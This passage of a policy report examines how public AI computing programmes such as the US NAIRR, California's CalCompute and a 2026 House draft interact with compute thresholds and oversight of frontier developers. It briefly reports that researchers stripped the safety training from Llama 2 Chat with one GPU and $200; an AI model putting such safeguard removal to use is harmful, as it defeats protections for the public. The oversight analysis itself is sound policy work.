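The bill has changed a good deal since 2023. The Senate committee rewrote it in 2024, so the table compares the beginning and end of a longer process.

| | Senate bill as introduced in 2023 | Senate bill as introduced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Safe, reliable and trustworthy AI; wider access, including for underrepresented groups; more research capacity; testing and evaluation of AI systems | AI research and research that uses AI; AI skills for American workers |
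| Control | A committee from several agencies, chaired by the head of the White House science office, with an NSF office and an outside operator | An NSF office, which may delegate tasks to outside organisations |
| Checks on results | Performance measures, a yearly evaluation and periodic independent assessments | A public annual report from the NSF and an advisory committee |

The most important loss for AI oversight is the fourth purpose, testing AI systems that American companies and agencies use. The NSF could still support such testing as "AI research", but the 2026 bill would give it no particular reason to. The bill also drops independent assessment and would have the NSF report on its own programme.

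Unlike the Task Force's draft bill, the 2026 bill has no safety review or audits for projects. It requires only an application process and compliance with existing federal rules on research security. It would bar anyone who works for certain foreign governments, including China's and Russia's. These rules concern who the user is and whether a foreign government influences the work, so an American team with no foreign ties could pass them whatever it planned to build.

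FedScoop wrote that the new Senate bill would provide "structured access" to AI models. The bill's text only lists models among the resources that the NSF should coordinate, so the agency could offer them through a controlled interface or as free downloads. The bill also calls for the NSF to encourage users to make their software open source, as the Task Force had, with no exception for software that others might misuse.

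### What the money would buy

Unlike the Task Force's draft, the 2026 Senate bill does not authorise a specific sum. It would let the NSF charge some users for access and keep the fees, as long as it also offered a free tier. Fees from small companies might cover part of the cost of serving them, but those fees are unlikely to pay for many supercomputers, because the NAIRR exists for people who cannot afford commercial prices.

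The NSF has begun to replace the pilot with something more permanent. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build one website for all users, offer training and support, and coordinate the public and private suppliers, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The Task Force gave much the same jobs to its Operating Entity. The Texas centre's director, Dan Stanzione, served on the Task Force.

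A month earlier the NSF had announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. States, cities, universities, companies and charities will form regional partnerships to provide computing and train people to use it. The NSF presented the programme as a response to a July 2026 report by the White House science office, *Science: A New Golden Age*.

Congress has also considered smaller sums for the NAIRR itself. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the House passed a fiscal 2026 spending bill with $30 million in new NAIRR money. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for this funding.

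| Purpose | Task Force's plan | Later funding |
|---|---|---|
| Running the resource | $60–70 million a year | $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year |
| Computing, data and training | $375 million a year | $100 million in total for regional hubs |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million a year | No sum in the 2026 Senate bill |
| NAIRR as a whole | $440–450 million a year | $30 million for fiscal 2026 in the bill the House passed |

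The operations centre will have about 12% of what the Task Force wanted for the same kind of work after the first year. The entire hubs programme would pay for about three months of the Task Force's computing, data and training. A generous estimate adds the sums together as if the NSF spent all the hubs' money in one year:

$7 million + $100 million + $30 million = $137 million

That is 31% of the planned $440 million. The figure may include some money twice, because the NSF could pay for the operations centre out of its NAIRR funding. The true share is probably much lower.

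The shortfall arose mainly because the Task Force's budget depended on a law that Congress did not pass. Biden could order a pilot but could not fund the $2.6 billion plan, and his order directed the NSF to look for resources that agencies and companies already had. This was an inexpensive way to start a programme, but it also made a permanent budget seem less urgent, because the NSF could report new pilot users every year without one.

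The table exaggerates the gap in computing power, however. The NSF pays for machines such as Frontera and Expanse from other budgets, and the Texas centre is building the NSF's new flagship computing facility, which Stanzione expects NAIRR users to rely on. The table also omits companies' donations. A fair comparison would count the computing hours NAIRR users receive, minus any taken from other scientists.

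The pool of users may also have grown, since both the hubs programme and the 2026 bill emphasise science done with AI as well as research on AI. A chemist who uses AI to search for new materials has a good claim to public compute, but every such user leaves less for the small group who need to train or examine large models. Demand from other sciences could easily use up all the compute the NSF provides.

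### California's two bills

California's legislators also combined duties for large developers with public compute, in two bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. Operators of large clusters, defined by the same computing speed and network connections as in Biden's order, would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train such a model. This requirement was the closest American legislation came to the KYC rule that Whittlestone and colleagues wanted.

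SB 1047 also called for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. A consortium of experts would first design it, preferably for a site within the University of California.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. His objection was to the rules for developers, not to CalCompute, but a governor cannot veto only part of an ordinary bill, so the cluster was lost too. Combining the rules with the cluster had probably won the bill some support among academics and start-ups, but it also exposed an uncontroversial plan for public computing to one of the fiercest lobbying campaigns in AI policy.

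Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and developers of frontier models must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers.

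CalCompute returned in SB 53, but only as a plan. Fourteen people from universities, labour organisations and other groups were to propose a design, estimate its cost and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The law provided no money, and its CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature funds it in a budget. The duties on developers began on 1 January 2026 regardless of funding. If everyone kept to the timetable, California would begin 2027 with a year's experience of overseeing developers and a proposal for a cluster. Congress had started the NAIRR in much the same way six years earlier, with a law that ordered a study.

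### A federal bill with both aims

In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combined both aims in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Title I covers frontier models and outside audits of their developers, and title IV includes the NAIRR among its research provisions.

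The draft again uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order applied to a model "trained using" that amount, but Obernolte and Trahan would also count the compute used in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. This would prevent a company from staying below the threshold by moving work to a later stage. Better algorithms would still pose a problem, as they do for any fixed threshold.

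Under the draft, licensed private organisations would audit frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue and judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. It defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through certain means such as cyberattacks or weapons. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the auditors' reports. This would go further than Biden's reporting rule because outsiders would have to check each company's work, and a later president could not cancel the requirement alone.

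The draft would also replace many state laws on AI. Such a federal law could override the duties in SB 53, but California could presumably still build CalCompute, because buying computers for researchers does not regulate AI models.

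## Whether wider access to computing weakens oversight

Biden's order, California's two bills and the 2026 discussion draft in Congress all include both public compute and duties for large developers, but their drafters never explained how one would affect the other. Some researchers worry that AI becomes harder to oversee when more people can train powerful models. Others think oversight will fail unless people outside the companies have their own computing power. The AI Now Institute and its allies consider the power of the companies that sell the chips and run the clouds a more basic problem.

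Part of the disagreement comes from the word "democratise", a form of which appears in the title of the NAIRR Task Force's plan. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits, and giving more people a say in decisions about it. These aims can conflict. A university that publishes a powerful model helps developers everywhere, but it also makes a decision on everyone else's behalf that a later vote cannot reverse. Public compute mainly lets more people develop AI. Compute governance can give the public more say if the regulator is accountable to voters, though it may only move power from companies to officials.

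### More groups that can train large models

A regulator can watch five companies more easily than five hundred laboratories. Similarly, Sastry and colleagues are concerned that governments may find it harder to agree on responsible uses of compute if many of them have a lot of it. They also warn that AI development on subsidised compute can carry the same risks as any other. They expect the great majority of academics and non-profits to do useful work with this compute, but note that in other fields poorly supervised grants have paid for unethical or needlessly risky research. They conclude that governments should supervise subsidised compute rather than withhold it.

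Supporters of public compute can reply that academics use far too little of it to concern a regulator of frontier models. Training a copy of GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Biden's reporting threshold was 10²⁶:

3 × 10²³ ÷ 10²⁶ ≈ 1/300

Even the whole American resource would have been small by this standard. The Task Force wanted about 50 million node-hours in the first year and set aside 625,000 for each project on the scale of GPT-3:

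50 million ÷ 625,000 = 80 projects

80 × 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

By this measure, all the users together would have needed four years to do as much computing as one reportable training run. But the measure implies that each chip performs only about 35 trillion operations a second, which is slow even for an A100. Newer chips do much more computing in the same number of hours.

| Basis of the estimate | One GPU-hour | One GPT-3-scale team (2.5 million GPU-hours) | All users in the first year (200 million GPU-hours) |
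|---|---|---|---|
| The Task Force's yardstick | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| A100 at 40% utilisation | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H100 at 40% utilisation | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

With A100s the total comes close to the threshold, and with H100s it is nearly three times the threshold. However, the threshold applies to a single training run. One of the largest teams would still reach only about a twenty-eighth of it on H100s. To cross it, a project would need:

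10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

That is about a third of the resource's total capacity in its first year. Nobody could use that much without the managers knowing, because the managers would have to turn away thousands of other researchers to provide it.

The margin is shrinking in Britain. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold if it did nothing else. A machine twenty times as powerful would need less than four weeks, and the government has promised that much growth for the whole AIRR by 2030. Whether public users stay far below the threshold will then depend on how the operator divides up the machine.

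Most users will probably continue to use little compute. *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Davies and Vipra, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 20 people who design, run or scrutinise public compute in several countries. Interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of GPUs for development work.

Biology is the main exception to the reply about small users. Biden's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was only 10²³ operations, because such a model might help someone design a weapon. That many operations take about 69,000 GPU-hours on H100s or Isambard-AI's similar chips, which is well within the range of Britain's Innovator awards. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train. They also found that one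 existing model seemed to meet the biological threshold in early 2024. A publicly funded biology group could therefore train the kind of model that most concerns a regulator.

### When leading models need less compute

Being far below 10²⁶ FLOP is also less reassuring if companies no longer need that much computation. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported further details from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that some of the models had used considerably less, and that a rule based on that threshold alone could miss capable models. The threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

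Anthropic described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

Public projects come much closer to the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size would take about seven million GPU-hours on H100s, less than three times what the Task Force planned to give a GPT-3-scale team. Isambard-AI could finish it in 53 days. A grant fixed in GPU-hours also provides more FLOP whenever the operator buys faster chips. On chips three times as fast as the H100, a GPT-3-scale team with the planned US grant would cross the lower threshold without a larger allocation.

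Anthropic's proposal, like the heaviest duties in SB 53, covers only large developers, so it would not apply to a small academic team. This is a practical way to spare academics paperwork, but it would also exempt a small group that built an equally capable model. The exemption makes most sense for groups whose funder already reviews their largest projects.

For universities, cheaper training looks like good news. A model that once needed a company's budget may come within reach of a public facility. But Anthropic has not given universities the methods that made its training efficient, and developing such methods takes many experiments besides the final run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Suppose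 an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent:

69 million GPU-hours × $3 ≈ $210 million

A run at the old threshold would cost about 2% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Much of the rest went to serving customers, but the company can also afford many failed experiments. A public facility that could match one of its training runs would still be far from matching its research overall.

The effect of wider access on compute governance depends on whether regulators care about a fixed level of ability or about the most capable models of the day. Sastry and colleagues explain that better algorithms and cheaper chips steadily reduce the compute needed for any given ability. If models become dangerous at some fixed level, more and more groups will be able to build a dangerous one. But the companies with the most compute can use the same improvements to build more capable models, so the newest abilities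 should still appear first in a few places that a regulator can watch.

Forum users disagreed about the disclosure for much the same reason. backslashN was thinking of Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public while governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models might not be among those below 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the important question is how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov guessed that one of the strongest, Claude Fable 5.0, had needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods could produce an equally good model with about 10²⁶. If so, the old threshold would still be roughly right for such models, but probably not for long.

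Companies have suggested measures other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's average error at predicting text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Outsiders would also have to get the loss figure from the company, whereas they can estimate a cluster's compute from its chips and power supply.

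A company could also disclose how it divides all its compute among different kinds of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this and says that outside evaluators will check the figures. This oversight does not depend on a single training run exceeding a threshold, and it would not burden universities. It suits the present situation better than a threshold alone, because a company with $10 billion of computing a quarter deserves attention even if none of its runs is unusually large. It would still miss a small group with an efficient method.

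### What the operator of a public facility can see

The managers of a public supercomputer start with more information than most regulators. They have each project's application, which describes the work, and logs of who used how many chips and for how long. But they can't tell from these records what a program was doing. A group could apply to study protein folding and use some of its hours to train a different model.

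*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists checking that researchers use public compute for its stated purpose as an unsolved problem. It suggests "workload classification", which means identifying what kind of job a machine is running. Administrators would have to do this without prying into users' work or exposing people whose data appear in an experiment. A public facility would be a good place to develop such checks, because users can accept them as a condition of the grant and the stakes are lower than at a company. If the checks worked there, regulators would have better reason to try them on commercial clouds.

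Shared resources often last because their users accept rules and monitoring. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work to AI and treats the NAIRR and Europe's public supercomputers as examples of pooled compute. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had survived for generations. Their users tended to have clear rules about who could take what, monitors who answered to them, and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence.

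This tradition supports the view that access and monitoring belong together, but it applies to only part of the problem. Farmers who share an irrigation system watch for neighbours who take too much water, but have little reason to care what those neighbours grow. Similarly, researchers who share a supercomputer have a strong interest in stopping anyone who wastes its computing time, but less interest in stopping a harmful model whose victims would be outsiders.

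Oversight also depends on the form of the subsidy. An operator can withdraw time on a shared machine, but a government that gives a professor money for chips has much less control afterwards. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists prefer giving people cash to giving them goods, because recipients usually know best what they need. CSET's survey respondents also chose grants more often than compute. Grants would therefore serve many researchers better, but machine time is easier to supervise. This trade-off matters little for a professor who wants two GPUs and a programmer. The largest projects need a shared machine anyway, so the government gives up little by insisting on machine time for them.

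Some governments already attach conditions to access. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) reports that China's conditions include registration of large language models and rules about where users are based. A later study by Davies and Vipra found that several countries were exploring conditions, most often open publication or a particular licence. China's example shows that a state can supply compute and track what people build with it, but a state can use registration for censorship as easily as for safety.

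Open publication is harder to reconcile with oversight, because an operator cannot take back a model that a group has released. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A funder could encourage training on public machines while restricting publication of the few models that others might seriously misuse.

### Whether subsidies speed up AI

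People who want AI to develop more slowly have another reason to dislike subsidies, because more researchers with more chips will probably make AI more capable sooner. Sastry and colleagues think that government support for chip manufacturing has already had this effect by lowering companies' costs and helping them expand production.

Public compute on the scale Congress considered could hardly change the overall pace of AI development. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, the Task Force's six-year budget would have lasted about three and a half weeks. Academics could have more influence through their ideas than through the models they train. A professor who finds a way to train models with less compute will usually publish it, and every company can then use it on far larger machines. Such a discovery would also lower the amount of compute regulators have to watch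 for. This risk is hard to quantify, but it is more plausible than a university overtaking the leading companies.

A government can reduce this risk by choosing which research to support. Sastry and colleagues favour "differential technological development", which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that increase it. They expect AI with dangerous abilities to eventually run on hardware that no regulator can control, so they would use the largest computers that regulators can control to prepare defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

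Besiroglu and colleagues proposed four priorities for public compute:

- understanding and scrutinising large models
- making them safer, more secure and more robust
- building open-source models for problems with little commercial value, such as neglected tropical diseases and languages with few resources
- exploring uncertain ideas that might lead to new approaches to AI

The first two would support oversight most directly. The other two are scientifically well justified but could give regulators more to watch. A new approach to AI might make training much cheaper, and an open model for tropical diseases could be subject to the strict threshold for biology. Safety research can also speed up AI development. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that companies have their own reasons to study the limitations of their models, since a more reliable system is also more useful to customers. Directing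 compute towards safety therefore improves the balance of research but does not guarantee that AI will advance more slowly.

Some ways of slowing AI would reduce access to computing. Governments could limit the number of AI chips manufacturers produce each year, but Sastry and colleagues warn that this would raise prices, especially for people who already struggle to afford compute. Universities would be among the first to suffer. Sastry and colleagues also describe a "compute reserve", in which a government or group of governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and resell them or rent out computing time. This body would decide both who got access and how fast the industry grew. It could favour universities, but nobody outside it could easily check how it used that power.

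A reporting rule for very large training runs has none of these effects on prices. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that Know Your Customer checks could cause problems later if a fixed threshold came to cover much of the industry.

### Computing power for outside scrutiny

Access can also help oversight, since outsiders need compute to check companies' claims. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that market pressure for safety is weak because customers cannot easily judge an AI system's risks, and that regulators often know too little to write good safety rules. A company may also gain more from releasing a product first than from testing it thoroughly.

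Academics have some advantages in testing AI systems. They can publish a serious flaw without damaging their employer's product, and tenured professors are hard to dismiss. Besiroglu and colleagues contrast this with the case of a Google researcher who reportedly lost her job after co-writing a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. Company researchers, however, can see how a product behaves among millions of customers. The two kinds of testing complement each other, but a compute divide weakens only academic testing.

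Giving hundreds of teams access to frontier models need not take much compute. If one copy of a model runs on 32 chips, a tenth of the Task Force's initial system of roughly 23,000 GPUs could keep about 70 copies running all year for the teams to share. The facility would still need the companies' permission to run the models.

An ordinary user account is a poor substitute for deeper access to a model. Reuel and colleagues cite research showing that tests that use only a model's answers can mislead and do little to explain failures. They suggest secure hardware on which an evaluator could run tests without seeing the unencrypted weights. Besiroglu and colleagues thought the NAIRR was well placed to set common rules for this kind of access, including how to protect intellectual property and admit a fair range of institutions. Such rules would probably improve oversight as much as several thousand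 more GPUs would.

Outsiders might also check the figures that companies report to regulators. But a developer may limit details of a training run to a small group of employees, and Sastry and colleagues warn that each further recipient gives competitors and spies another chance to steal them. A government could share the reports with a few vetted researchers on a secure system, but it could hardly give them to everyone with an account on a public supercomputer. The academics who can do most for oversight will therefore be far fewer than those who benefit from public compute.

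### Competition for attention and money

Public compute and oversight also compete for politicians' time. Officials pursuing one can easily neglect the other, as in the UK's Future of Compute Review, and putting both in one bill can cause both to fail, as in California.

Money is a weaker source of conflict. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal office that tests AI models, about 2% of what the Task Force wanted for the NAIRR each year. Competition for staff may be more serious. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that specialists in networking and in software for large computers are particularly scarce. A government testing office needs some of the same specialists, and companies pay them more than either the office or a public computing resource can.

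### Concentration as a harm in itself

In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), written for the AI Now Institute, Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West were more concerned with who sells and controls the chips than with who may use them. They traced AI's dependence on a handful of companies through hardware, software and data centres, and treated that concentration as a problem in its own right. Start-ups and universities often rent computing from companies that build competing AI systems. On this view, a dominant company is a problem even if its model is safe, because it can decide who else takes part and on what terms.

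Public compute reduces reliance on a few large companies less than its supporters hope. A government that wants a fast AI machine usually buys NVIDIA's chips, as Britain did for Isambard-AI, and a government that rents usually goes to the largest cloud companies. Davies and Vipra report that the American pilot combined $30 million of federal funding with $80 million in private-sector contributions. By their own valuation, companies supplied almost three-quarters of the total. The pilot gave more researchers computing time, but it also made the public programme dependent on the companies whose power it was meant to balance.

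Davies and Vipra warn of "value capture", in which private companies take most of the benefit of public spending. Companies may do so by supplying the machines, using them, or turning publicly funded research into products. Even publicly owned machines can strengthen a dominant chipmaker. Some of their interviewees said that governments that insist on hardware designed only for AI have fewer suppliers to choose from and less bargaining power.

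Switching suppliers is difficult too. Reuel and colleagues cite a finding that common machine-learning software can lose more than 40% of its key functions when developers move it to hardware it was not designed for. A public facility with unfamiliar chips might reduce dependence on NVIDIA but frustrate the researchers it was built to help. Davies and Vipra suggest that public facilities set aside part of their capacity to test hardware from smaller companies. This seems a sensible compromise, since most users could keep working on familiar chips.

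They do not expect purchasing alone to change the market. They want governments to consider using competition law as well, for example to require fair access to CUDA, the NVIDIA software that much of the field depends on. Governments might also restrict companies from both owning cloud infrastructure and competing in AI development with the customers who rent it.

Those remedies affect oversight more than public compute does. Compute governance is practical partly because so few companies make the chips and run the largest data centres. If competition policy produced many new chipmakers in several countries, regulators would find it harder to track every large shipment. Regulators who rely on concentration therefore have an interest in preserving it. But Sastry and colleagues warn that rules giving a government or a few companies more control over compute could help them suppress dissent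 or keep out competitors.

Separating cloud companies from AI developers would be easier to reconcile with oversight. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cloud company has a financial reason to allow too much use of its machines, so it should not decide who may train a risky model. The incentive is stronger when the company owns or has invested in the developer. An independent provider would have less reason to protect a developer, and a regulator could put more trust in its records of who used the chips and for how long.
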